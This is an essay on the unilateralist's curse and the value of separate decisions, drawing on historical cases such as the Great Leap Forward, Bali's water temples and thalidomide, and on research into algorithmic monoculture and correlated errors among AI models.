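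The curse resembles a problem in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's value. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the curse with Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. Austin reportedly expected that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

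A similar problem arises when every actor has a veto. Suppose the five permanent members of the UN Security Council all want what is best for the world, but each has a 10% chance of misjudging any resolution. At least one of them will then block a good resolution 41% of the time. A rule that requires everyone to agree therefore prevents rash action but also stops many good actions. A majority vote among the same five would block a good resolution less than 1% of the time, and would pass a bad one equally rarely.

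### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* for people in this situation who want to serve the common good. Under this principle, they would become less likely to act alone (or to veto alone), by just enough to cancel the curse. The principle doesn't require them to copy the most common behaviour, which is what conformist transmission means, and it can apply to a decision that nobody has made before.

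Actors can follow the principle by sharing evidence and arguments before deciding. This is the natural first step, but it may not produce agreement, and sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous. Alternatively, each actor can assume that it is the most optimistic of the group and lower its estimate accordingly. In one version of the model, projects vary in value about as much as people err in judging them. If there are two actors, each should then go ahead only if it estimates the project's value to be at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four actors, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

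People can also keep their own opinion but leave the decision to the group, a policy that Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would work, since it leaves one judge instead of many, but a law, a custom or a majority vote would work better. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they had discussed its dangers together, and the pause held until a 1975 conference at Asilomar produced guidelines. This is harder between countries, because if scientists defer to their own national laws, the country with the most optimistic government decides for the world.

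Customs and institutions may already give some of this protection. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks a single city is very unlikely to start cooling the planet over the rest of the world's objections, because governments are used to negotiating such matters. Institutions also often limit the harm from individual errors. For example, a researcher can safely propose a doubtful drug because later tests exist to catch its side effects. Armstrong sees three exceptions: rare but extreme disasters, areas with little regulation, and new technologies. These cases matter most for irreversible mistakes, and in them institutions have no earlier disaster to learn from.

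The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* suggests that people's ordinary reluctance to stand out may already do what the principle is meant to do. If so, anyone who also followed the principle deliberately would be too timid. Conformity does discourage people from being the first to do something new and dangerous, since nobody else has done it yet.

But ordinary conformity doesn't grow stronger as more actors gain the power to cause harm, and it has little influence on the people least inclined to conform. Suppose it halves each actor's chance of making the mistake, from 10% to 5%. Among ten societies that could ruin only themselves, that would halve the average loss. With twenty governments that could each release a global hazard, it would lower the chance of a release only from 88% to 64%. Lowering that chance to 10% would require each government's chance of making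 the mistake to fall to about 1 in 200.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that actors are less exposed to the unilateralist's curse if they consider why nobody else has acted. Suppose that an action is equally likely to be good or bad, that each judge is right 90% of the time, and that you think it is good. If you then learn that two others considered it and declined, the chance that it is good falls to 10%. One reader objected that learning from others like this is just a form of the principle of conformity. The inference also works only if the others judged for themselves. If they held back because everybody else was holding back, as in an information cascade, their inaction is almost no evidence of danger.

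### Good acts that deference would have stopped

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how badly the war in Vietnam was going. Most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people and obeyed the result, the public would not have seen the documents. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case and concede that following their principle throughout history might not have done good overall.

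*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, goes further and argues that independent action usually does far more good than harm. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands, Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. The post adds that dissenters already face prison, lawsuits and lost promotions, so they hardly need a new principle to discourage them.

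Most of these cases differ from the curse. Tubman and the slaveholders disagreed about the goal itself, not just how to reach it. Semmelweis could try handwashing in one clinic without endangering patients elsewhere. Petrov's independent judgment made an irreversible act less likely. These examples give good reasons to let people dissent and experiment, but not to let any one of twenty governments alter the atmosphere. Ellsberg's case is harder because publishing secrets is irreversible.

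Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did harm. They also suggest that past societies may have suppressed independence so strongly that the unilateralist's curse brought them closer to the right amount of it. Scientists now win prizes for being original and being first, so that older restraint may have mostly disappeared from science.

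Rivalry discourages waiting, because a country that waits may lose the prize to another. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, in which a catastrophe would harm every competitor. It finds conditions in which rivals rush to deploy the technology even though they expect the result to do more harm than good. A higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rivals make a choice that is bad for society. In such cases competition removes the value of waiting, and even a visible accident might not restore it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful. In its model, two nearly equal rivals can both find it in their own interest to pause if they would lose more in a catastrophe than they could expect to gain by racing.

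Many separate actors can also help against a global danger if one of them finds a safeguard that the rest will copy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that if one state learned how to make advanced AI reliably do what people intend, and shared the method, other states would probably adopt it. If each of ten states had a 10% chance of finding such a method, the chance that at least one did would be 65%. But if each also had a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a catastrophic system, the chance of at least one release would also be 65%, and the safeguard would have to come before the release to prevent it.

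Separation therefore helps against ruin that stays within one society, but hurts when any society can release a hazard that reaches all of them. If each decision has a 10% chance of failing, ten societies deciding independently will almost certainly not all suffer local ruin, but the chance that at least one releases a global hazard is 65%, compared with 10% for a single shared decision. Ideally, governments would decide separately about local risks and together about global ones, but they often can't tell beforehand which kind they face. When countries first allowed chlorofluorocarbons, they seemed to be making domestic decisions about refrigerators and spray cans.

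## Societies that changed everything at once, and some that did not

In 1958, at the start of the Great Leap Forward, China moved about 500 million peasants into communes within a few months, changed how they farmed and told them to kill the country's sparrows. The famine that followed was the deadliest on record. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of 16.5 to 45 million deaths. The disaster looks like strong evidence that societies need protection from sudden change. Whether conformity or custom could have provided that protection depends on who made the decision, what became of the old practices, whether anybody tested the new ones, whether others could wait to see the results, and whether people could undo the damage.

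### The Great Leap Forward

Mao Zedong pushed for rapid industrialization over the objections of Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who were in charge of economic planning (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016, *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*). In 1958 Mao forced both to confess their mistakes, and the party purged or ousted provincial leaders who had been cautious. About 41 million people, a fifth of the agricultural workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958, many of them to make iron and steel.

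Those who stayed on the land had to farm in new ways. Officials told them to crowd seedlings together and plough much deeper than usual. *25. What was the Great Leap Forward?* traces these methods to Soviet pseudo-scientists who believed that plants of the same type would not compete with one another. An official 1958 pamphlet from Foreign Languages Press celebrated the change: "the old technical norms in agriculture have been broken".

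In at least one case, farmers had already tried the new method and rejected it. In *The Mao Era in Objects*, Matten describes a two-wheeled, double-shared plough based on a Soviet design. It suited sandy or light clay soils, but not China's small terraced plots, and it was expensive and complicated. Factories made 1.7 million of them in 1956, and many hung unused in farmers' houses. In early 1958 Mao began a campaign to restore the plough's reputation, and officials promoted it across the country again.

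The Leap did not discard everything traditional. *A Revolution Across Art and Science* (HKU Press, 2026), edited by Christine Ho and Sigrid Schmalzer, describes campaigns that drew on peasants' folk knowledge of the weather and publicized the insecticides peasants made from local plants. Officials seem to have welcomed peasants' knowledge when they thought it would raise output but ignored it when it was a reason for caution.

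The government also thought it had tested collective farming. An, Li and Yang (2001), in *China's Great Leap*, point out that harvests grew between 1953 and 1957, while peasants were joining collectives. This apparent success became an argument for the communes of 1958, but the communes were far larger than the earlier collectives, and peasants could no longer leave them.

The Soviet Union had already run a more relevant trial when it collectivized its farms around 1930. Meng and colleagues cite an estimate of up to 6.5 million deaths in the famine that followed. China copied the Soviet model a generation later, which should have been long enough to learn from the result. But the Soviet government had denied the famine, and Chinese planners still believed that large collective farms would be more productive. China published no official data on its own famine until the late 1970s. Between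 1975 and 1979, the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia attempted what they called a "Super Great Leap Forward", and well over a million people died of hunger, disease and execution. The decades between these attempts did little good because each disaster stayed largely hidden or later planners explained it away.

### How false reports turned a bad harvest into a famine

Chinese officials had long tried out policies in a few places before extending them. During the Great Leap Forward, they mostly used such places as models that others had to copy, and local leaders competed to have their own areas chosen. On 8 June 1958, a commune in Henan claimed a wheat harvest of 2,015 jin per mu, or about 15 tonnes a hectare. Three weeks later, a claim from Hebei reached 5,103 jin. By September, officials in Guangdong were reporting 60,437 jin of rice per mu, or about 450 tonnes a hectare, more than sixty times today's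 average Chinese rice yield.

All 22 provinces in Fan and colleagues' data exaggerated their grain output for 1958, by between 13% (Jilin) and 308% (Shandong). National leaders began to worry about what to do with the apparent surplus. They cut the area sown with grain from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959, when China's net grain exports reached a record 4.2 million tonnes. Grain output fell by 15% that year and by another 16% in 1960.

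Even so, Meng and colleagues calculate that after the state took its share, rural areas had on average almost three times the food needed to avoid high mortality. The state set each region's grain quota in advance, based on the expected harvest, and took a larger share from productive regions.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two villages each need 80 tonnes of grain. The state expects one to harvest 200 tonnes and the other 100, so it sets quotas of 120 and 20. Both harvests turn out a fifth smaller than expected, at 160 and 80 tonnes. If officials still collect the full quotas, the more productive village keeps only 40 tonnes and the other keeps 60. Both villages go hungry even though together they grew 50% more grain than they needed.

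This account fits the death rates, which in the famine years, but not in other years, were higher in regions that produced more food per person. Meng and colleagues attribute 32 to 43% of the deaths to these inflexible quotas.

An and colleagues attributed 52% of the fall in harvests to the state taking so much grain that peasants became too weak to work properly, and 29% to the transfer of labour and other resources to industry. Bad weather, which the government blamed, accounted for 16%. The published version, Li and Yang's *The Great Leap Forward*, reduced the combined share of the two policies from over 80% to 61%. The shares depend on the method, but both versions attribute most of the loss to policy.

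People who ran out of grain ate bark, roots and wild plants. According to *Famine Foods*, some poisoned themselves because they did not know how to prepare unfamiliar species. The Burke and Wills expedition had made a similar mistake with nardoo.

### Two billion sparrows

Researchers can isolate the harm done by the campaign against sparrows better than the harm done by most other parts of the Leap. According to *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025), farmers told Mao that sparrows ate grain. The farmers were right, but sparrows also feed insects to their young. Mao listed sparrows as one of four pests to eliminate, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes.

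The biologist Zhu Xi warned against this, citing other countries' experience. Frederick the Great had tried to get rid of Prussia's sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of insects and had to import new birds. Cities in the United States and Australia had brought in sparrows to control pests. Mao went ahead anyway. People smashed nests and eggs, shot at birds with slingshots, and banged pots to keep them in the air until they died of exhaustion. They killed an estimated two billion sparrows in 1958 and 1959.

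Nobody had counted China's sparrows beforehand, so Frank and colleagues used recent sightings and data on soil, elevation and climate to estimate how well each county suited the birds. Before the campaign against sparrows, harvests in suitable and unsuitable counties had followed similar trends. Afterwards, a county whose suitability was one standard deviation higher lost an extra 5.3% of its rice and 8.7% of its wheat. The state still took more grain from the suitable counties, apparently because planners expected the campaign to increase harvests. In 1960 the same difference in suitability meant 3.3 more deaths per 1,000 people, or 9.6% of the average death rate that year.

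Frank and colleagues attribute nearly two million deaths to the campaign, which would be between 4 and 12% of the famine's total. This estimate uses habitat suitability as a stand-in for the sparrows that had been killed. Rats, flies and mosquitoes thrive in many of the same places, so the study can't fully separate the effects of the four campaigns. But killing rats should have saved grain, so their loss is unlikely to explain the smaller harvests.

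In this case, people's inability to act together protected them more than any custom did. If one village had killed its sparrows, new ones would soon have come from the next village. Only a national campaign could nearly wipe out the species. A trial in one county might have looked like a success, because birds from outside would have kept eating the insects.

The government reversed the policy in 1960 and replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests. Rice and wheat harvests in the affected counties recovered by about 1965. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, although Frank and colleagues found this hard to confirm. If it did, China could restore its sparrows partly because the Soviet Union still had sparrows.

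### Did conformity fail, or did it cause the disaster?

Custom did lead to some resistance. Farmers hung the new ploughs on their walls, and older people doubted that seedlings should grow so close together. This resistance failed because the government could order everyone to adopt the change at once, so it didn't have to spread from farmer to farmer or reach an adoption threshold.

Among officials, agreement with superiors drove the disaster. Officials copied whatever their superiors rewarded, which is closer to payoff bias, and they knew that caution could end their careers. Conformist transmission, as defined earlier, would have led them to copy the most common claim and report similar harvests, but the claims kept rising as each commune tried to beat the last. It wasn't an information cascade either, since officials could see the real harvests in their own fields and had to hide what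 they knew.

Mao recognized part of the problem for a time. In *Intra Party Correspondence*, Mao (1959) told officials at every level to ignore targets from above and set realistic ones. He called rigid orders to plant crops close together "very harmful" and admitted that pressure from superiors had led to many false claims. That summer Peng Dehuai (1959), the defence minister, wrote to Mao about the Leap's shortcomings. Mao circulated the letter among the party's leaders, and Peng lost all positions of power, after which few officials would have believed an invitation to speak honestly.

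Fan and colleagues tried to use two flows of grain to work out who knew about the famine. The central government decided how much grain to move between provinces, while provincial officials decided how much to return to their own peasants. By 1959, provinces with worse famines were returning more grain to peasants, but the central government didn't reduce its demands on the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial leaders knew about the famine while the central government largely did not. But the figures would look the same if national leaders had known and put industry and exports first, as some historians believe. Mao's letter shows at least that he knew before the worst year of the famine that the reported yields were false.

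The evidence on officials' careers is weaker than it once seemed. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who could still hope for promotion. They reported that political rank alone explained 16.83% of the excess death rate. The American Political Science Review, which published the paper, later issued an *Expression of Concern* (2023) warning that errors might make the core findings unreliable and that the original data were unavailable.

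*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) compared only officials ranked just above or below the line between full and alternate members. The difference in grain procurement near that line was three times the average difference between all full and all alternate members. This supports the idea that ambition made officials take more grain, but not the earlier estimate of how many deaths it caused. The purges and the race to report record harvests are better evidence that political pressure mattered, but they don't show how much of the famine it explains.

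### Bali's water temples

Rice farmers on Bali share water that flows down from terrace to terrace. They belong to irrigation associations called subaks, whose members meet at water temples and agree on when to plant. If neighbouring fields lie fallow together, many pests starve, but if too many farmers plant together, they all need water at the same time.

In the 1970s, Indonesian officials promoted the fast-growing rice of the Green Revolution, a worldwide effort to raise harvests with new seeds, fertilizer and pesticides. They told Balinese farmers to plant as often as possible instead of following the planting schedules set by their temples. Plant breeders had tested the rice, but nobody had tested the effect of whole valleys abandoning those schedules. Harvests rose at first, but within a few years water shortages and plagues of insects were destroying crops. Many farmers returned to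 the temple schedules in the 1980s.

The anthropologist Stephen Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer showed in 1993 how such a system could work without a central planner. They built a computer model of 172 subaks along two rivers and gave each one a random planting schedule. After each year, every subak copied whichever neighbour had the best harvest. Subaks soon formed groups with the same schedule, much like the real temple groups. Copying success had produced an arrangement that suited the whole valley, although no farmer in the model was aiming for it.

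The model shows only that the temple system could have developed this way. The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich objected that it leaves out politics and history, and Brigitta Hauser-Schäublin argued that Balinese kings had done more to organize irrigation than Lansing allowed. Abandoning the temple schedules may not have caused all the damage. Brown planthoppers also badly damaged rice in other parts of Indonesia, partly because pesticides killed the spiders that ate them. In 1986 the government banned 57 pesticides from rice fields.

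Bali recovered more easily than China because the temples, the priests and farmers who remembered the old schedules had outlasted the policy. People could therefore resume the custom within a season or two. If the policy had lasted two generations, it might have been much harder to reverse.

### The Xhosa cattle-killing

In 1856 Nongqawuse, a Xhosa girl in what is now South Africa, said the ancestors had given her a message. The dead would rise, bring new cattle and grain, and drive out the white settlers, but first the Xhosa had to kill all their cattle, destroy their grain and stop planting. Her uncle Mhlakaza spread the prophecy, and the Xhosa king, Sarhili, supported it.

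The Xhosa had recently lost a long war and much of their land to the British. A lung disease from Europe was also killing their cattle, so many owners may have expected to lose their herds anyway. The prophecy's demand to kill every animal was new, but it built on customs that people already trusted. The Xhosa sacrificed cattle to their ancestors, and an earlier prophet had told them to kill animals of certain colours.

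The prophecy also made waiting look dangerous. It required everybody to obey, so when the dead failed to appear in August 1856, believers could blame those who had kept their cattle, and the pressure on doubters grew. The historian Jeff Peires estimates that people had killed about 400,000 cattle by the time the last date passed in February 1857. About 40,000 people starved. The population of British Kaffraria, the colonial territory where many of them lived, fell by about three-quarters as people died or left to find food and work. The governor, George Grey, used the famine to take more land and to send Xhosa people to work for white farmers.

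Colonial officials claimed that the chiefs had planned the cattle killing so that hunger would drive the Xhosa to war. Many Xhosa have believed that Grey deceived Nongqawuse. In *The Dead Will Arise* (1989), Peires rejected both theories and treated the movement as an understandable response to conquest and cattle disease, shaped partly by Christian ideas about resurrection. Peires identified Mhlakaza as a former Anglican convert, but Sheila Boniface Davies later argued that the evidence for this was poor. Helen Bradford criticized accounts that gave too little attention to Nongqawuse and other women.

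The dispute affects what the case can show about tradition. Custom failed to keep out a dangerous new belief if the main ideas came from Christian teaching, but supplied much of the danger itself if they came from Xhosa religion. Either way, pressure to conform seems to have slowed the killing in areas where chiefs and neighbours refused to take part, and hastened it where most people believed. The minority who resisted the people around them and kept their cattle had the best chance of surviving.

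### Thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors soon prescribed it for morning sickness in dozens of countries. It caused missing or shortened limbs and other severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, many of whom died as infants.

The United States escaped most of this harm. An American company applied in September 1960 to sell the drug, which Germans had been taking for three years. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. Reports of nerve damage increased her doubts, although she did not yet know about the birth defects. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961, after doctors in Germany and Australia had linked it to the deformities. The American company had given samples to more than a thousand doctors, and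 about 17 children in the United States were born with injuries from the drug.

This is a clear example of staggered adoption limiting irreversible harm. Americans were safer because one regulator, Kelsey, applied a different standard and held to it under pressure from the company. If she had conformed to what most comparable countries were doing, she would probably have approved the drug.

The delay also worked because the harm appeared within months and was easy to recognize. The limb defects were so rare that a doctor who saw several cases had good reason to look for a cause. Despite clear evidence of harm, Canada kept thalidomide on sale for about three months after it was withdrawn in Germany.

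### China's later policy trials

After 1978 China's leaders relied more on gradual trials and less on national campaigns, a change that Frank and colleagues connect with the failure of earlier drastic policies. *Theorising the politics of famine* also reports that agrarian reforms became more cautious after the famine. One of the first big reforms let households farm their own plots and keep what they grew beyond a quota. It began in a few areas, including Anhui, where by one estimate 18% of the population had died in the famine. Other provinces followed once harvests there improved, and almost all rural households were farming this way by 1984. National grain output rose by about a third between 1978 and 1984, though higher grain prices and more fertilizer also helped.

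Shaoda Wang and David Yang examined more than 600 policy trials that the Chinese government had run since 1980. Over 80% of them were held in places that were richer than average. Local politicians also spent extra money to make the trials succeed, and couldn't keep this up once a policy became national. The central government didn't fully allow for either problem when it judged the results.

Trials can mislead a government when the trial counties are not typical of the country. Suppose a policy raises incomes by 4% in rich counties whose leaders support it with extra money, and lowers them by 1% everywhere else. If eight out of ten trial counties are of the favoured kind, the trials show an average gain of 3%. If only one county in ten is like that across the country, adopting the policy nationally lowers average incomes by 0.5%, even if every report from the trials was honest.

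These trials shared a weakness with the Leap, because the officials who ran them wanted to impress their superiors. They were still much safer than a national campaign, because a failure harmed a few counties instead of the whole country. But a local trial may miss harm that only appears when everyone takes part, as could have happened with the sparrows.

### When custom cost lives

Custom has also kept people from adopting practices that would have saved lives. During a smallpox epidemic in Boston in 1721, the minister Cotton Mather recommended inoculation, which meant infecting a healthy person with material from a smallpox sore. Mather had learned about it from Onesimus, an enslaved African man who had been inoculated as a child. The doctor Zabdiel Boylston inoculated about 240 people, and six of them, or about 2.5%, died. Among the nearly 6,000 people who caught smallpox in the usual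 way, about 14% died.

Most of Boston's doctors opposed inoculation, and somebody threw a bomb through Mather's window. The doctors' opposition was partly reasonable, because Boylston's inoculated patients could infect people who had not agreed to the risk. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of inoculation, since those who chose it could have been healthier than average. Inoculation was already a tradition in parts of Africa and Asia, where people had practised it for generations without knowing how it worked, so Bostonians had to go against their own custom to benefit from another society's.

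Resistance to handwashing is harder to defend. At Vienna's main maternity hospital in the 1840s, far more mothers died in the clinic staffed by doctors and medical students than in the one staffed by midwives. Ignaz Semmelweis concluded that the doctors were carrying something harmful from the corpses they dissected. In May 1847 he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths in their clinic fell from 18% of mothers in April to about 2% in June.

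Many doctors elsewhere remained unconvinced for years. Historians disagree about how much to blame the doctors' conservatism, since Semmelweis did not publish a full account until 1861, insulted critics and couldn't explain the result in terms of the medicine of the time. But a hospital could have tried handwashing for a month at little expense and almost no risk, and stopped if it didn't help. Refusing to try it led to deaths and did nothing to protect mothers.

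### The disasters nobody recorded

These cases can show how protection works or fails, but not how often each happens. Historians write about the Great Leap Forward because it killed millions of people. If a village council rejected a similar plan because nobody had ever farmed that way, there would probably be no record of the decision or of what the plan would have done.

Suppose societies in one world consider 100 ruinous policies and custom stops 90 of them, while societies in another consider only 10 and custom stops none. Historians in both worlds would find 10 disasters, and could not tell from those alone whether custom had prevented 90% of the possible ones or none. The missed benefits are just as hard to count, because nobody knows how many inventions as useful as inoculation never spread beyond one village.

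We can see that a society avoided a disaster when another society suffers it. We know that Kelsey's caution prevented harm only because other countries sold thalidomide. If every country had rejected the drug, she would be an unknown official who had delayed a sedative. Historical evidence therefore favours protection that comes from differences between societies, and tends to miss a filter that works everywhere.

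Choosing cases by their outcome also makes sudden change look more dangerous than it is. Sweden moved all its traffic from the left of the road to the right one morning in September 1967. The switch went well after years of preparation, and doing it gradually would have been deadly. Sweden's switch belongs in the comparison as much as the Great Leap Forward does, but people who collect examples of reckless reform have little reason to mention it.

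The historical record is least informative about the worst outcomes. Even the 45 million deaths in China were about 7% of its population, and the country could buy grain abroad once its government was willing to. None of these disasters threatened humanity as a whole, and nobody would have survived to record one that destroyed it. Humanity's long survival is therefore weak evidence that conformity or tradition would stop such a disaster, particularly one caused by a technology that earlier societies did not have.

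## Does AI advice make decisions more alike?

Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by disagreeing with regulators elsewhere. If every regulator had asked the same AI system about the drug, most of them might have judged it better than they did alone, but probably none would have disagreed. Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a region that grows a single crop variety.

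### A better adviser and a worse result

People who share an adviser fail together when it fails. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an adviser can also lower the average quality of decisions in ordinary conditions, even if the adviser is more accurate than the judgment it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluators or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

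In an example with invented figures, three candidates would be worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing to the firm that hired them. Each firm's own evaluators rank them correctly 60% of the time and otherwise produce a random order. The algorithm works the same way but is right 63% of the time.

| Who uses the algorithm | Average gain per firm |
|---|---|
| Neither firm | $66,000 each |
| One firm | $67,175 for that firm, $65,550 for the other |
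| Both firms | $65,750 each |

Each firm earns more by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each earns $250 less than when neither does. The firm that hires second bears the loss. If the first firm hired from a random list, a second firm using the same list gains $50,000 on average. It would gain $70,000 with its own evaluators, because they would often find a good candidate whom the first firm had overlooked.

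But the trap in this example exists only if the algorithm is right between 62.5% and 64% of the time. A more accurate one would benefit both firms. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also modest. In one with three firms, sharing the algorithm lowers each firm's average result from 0.552 to 0.551, and in one with two firms the loss is about 4%. Under one standard model of ranking, sharing has no effect. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

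But a bad hire can't ruin a firm in these models. When one bad choice could destroy a society, the chance that everyone makes that choice together matters much more than a small change in the average result. Separate judgments keep that chance low. The danger depends on how similar real AI systems' advice is and whether they make the same mistakes.

### How similar are the answers?

Cody Collier asked 65 models from 30 companies everyday questions and collected 127,918 answers. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) reports that 73% of the answers to a question about life-changing books named *Man's Search for Meaning*. When asked what to study, the models recommended computer science 90% of the time. An index fund, which spreads money across a whole market, was the pick in 98% of the answers that named an investment for $10,000.

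Similar advice can still be good. An index fund remains a sensible choice when many other savers buy it too, but a computer science degree may be worth less if nearly everybody has one. Collier asked the questions without personal details, whereas real users often mention their age, country or debts. Neely cautions that this is one person's experiment, though an independent recount found the same pattern with slightly different figures.

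In a larger study comparing chatbots with web search, *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright and colleagues (2025) asked 27 language models about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, marriage and the Falklands War. They phrased the request for each topic in 200 ways and broke the answers into about 70 million claims. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that every model gave less varied information than a Google search. Even the most varied, OpenAI's GPT-5, fell short by at least 18.7%.

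Wright and colleagues also found that variety had generally increased over time, so newer models may have narrowed the gap. People who search the web tend to read only the first few results, so they may see less of its variety than the comparison suggests. The advantage of search may also shrink as search companies replace links with AI answers. On topics specific to one country, the models' knowledge reflected English-language Wikipedia more than Wikipedia in the local language. This could make advice more alike in a way that matters for separation, because a government asking about its own country would get an outsider's view of it.

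*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found a similarly narrow range of answers in two fields of knowledge. When a question had many valid answers, leading models often repeated the same few standard ones.

The best-known evidence comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. They also measured similarity more generally, using software that turns each text into a list of numbers and scores how closely two lists match, from near 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. In one test, 61% of pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety.

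Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. In data from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues shared, rivers appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in only 3%. The original description was therefore wrong, but the answers were even more concentrated than it implied. Time was also an unusually favourable example for the hivemind claim, because answers about it were among the least varied across the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

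Their more serious objection is that the study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which score only about 0.11. Any two people answering the same question would score higher than that. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even those pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' figure of 61% is two to three times as high, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

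Nobody knows how much of that excess is specific to AI, because neither team has a sample of human answers for comparison. People, too, have likened time to a river since ancient Greece. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online but stopped because they suspected that AI had written most of the ones they found.

### Wrong in the same way

Models can give similar answers because they are all correct, so their mistakes are more useful evidence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one set of questions, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time. For questions with four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time.

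Models from the same developer or with the same basic design made more similar errors. Accurate models also made more similar errors, so as models improve, their remaining mistakes may increasingly coincide. Part of the reason may be that some wrong answers are nearly right, and good models are more likely to choose those. Even so, shared errors make a second model less reliable for checking the first.

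Suppose a government asks three AI models whether a policy is safe, and each model is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong once in 1,000 cases. If half of each model's errors come from a shared blind spot, all three will be wrong about once in 20. The government would see the same reassuring agreement in both situations.

So there is fairly good evidence for the correlated error that Chin and colleagues warn about. How much harm it does depends on how people use AI advice.

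### What happens to people's work

Experiments on writing show that a tool can help each person while making the group's work less varied. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers who received AI suggestions produced better stories, but the stories were more alike.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) examines how this effect grows as more people use AI. Participants wrote very short stories or proposed explanations for strange events, such as stars disappearing one by one. People working alone suggested a passing cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy, and an artist erasing an illusion. The AI suggested a sheet of dark matter, then a living sheet of dark matter, then a living wave of it.

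To estimate the variety in a whole population, Nguyen and colleagues combined work by people with and without AI. Pick two people at random from a population in which a share x uses AI. Their work differs on average by

(1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)M

where H is the average difference between two people working alone, A is the difference between two AI users, and M is the difference between one of each. As an illustration, let H be 1, A be 0.5 and M be 0.9. Variety falls to 0.93 when a quarter of people use AI, 0.83 at half, 0.68 at three quarters and 0.5 when everyone does. The first quarter of the population to adopt AI costs 7 points of variety and the last quarter costs 18. A society could therefore lose little variety at first and much more later, although each new user did the same thing as the previous ones.

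In the experiment, using AI generally improved the quality of the work but reduced its variety. Variety fell most when people copied the AI's answer, and less when they edited the AI's draft or the AI polished theirs. When the AI only suggested ideas and people did the writing, the explanations were more varied than those of people working alone, but the stories were slightly less varied.

These differences help explain why estimates of the average effect can disagree. In a 2025 meta-analysis of research on AI and creativity, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel found that working with AI reduced the variety of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, usually considered a large effect. A meta-analysis would find a larger effect if people in its studies copied AI output than if they mostly used it for suggestions, so we can't infer much from its average about a use that few of its studies tested.

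Copying AI's answers may become more common as AI improves. Heydari cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI did much better than people alone, but on average did worse than the better of the two working alone. If the AI is usually better, a person who wants a good result may do best to accept its answer unchanged. The loss of variety may also persist. Nguyen and colleagues mention research by Zhou and others in which people's work remained similar after they lost access to AI.

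Nguyen and colleagues assigned participants to use AI in particular ways and calculated the effect of adoption by mixing the results. They did not observe people choosing whether to adopt it. Real users might choose AI for some tasks and not others, or learn to ask it for unusual ideas.

### From stories to policy

Originality is useful in a story but not in a finance ministry's inflation estimate. Variety helps policy decisions when it brings in different evidence, methods or objections. There is less research on whether AI reduces that kind of variety than on whether it makes stories more alike.

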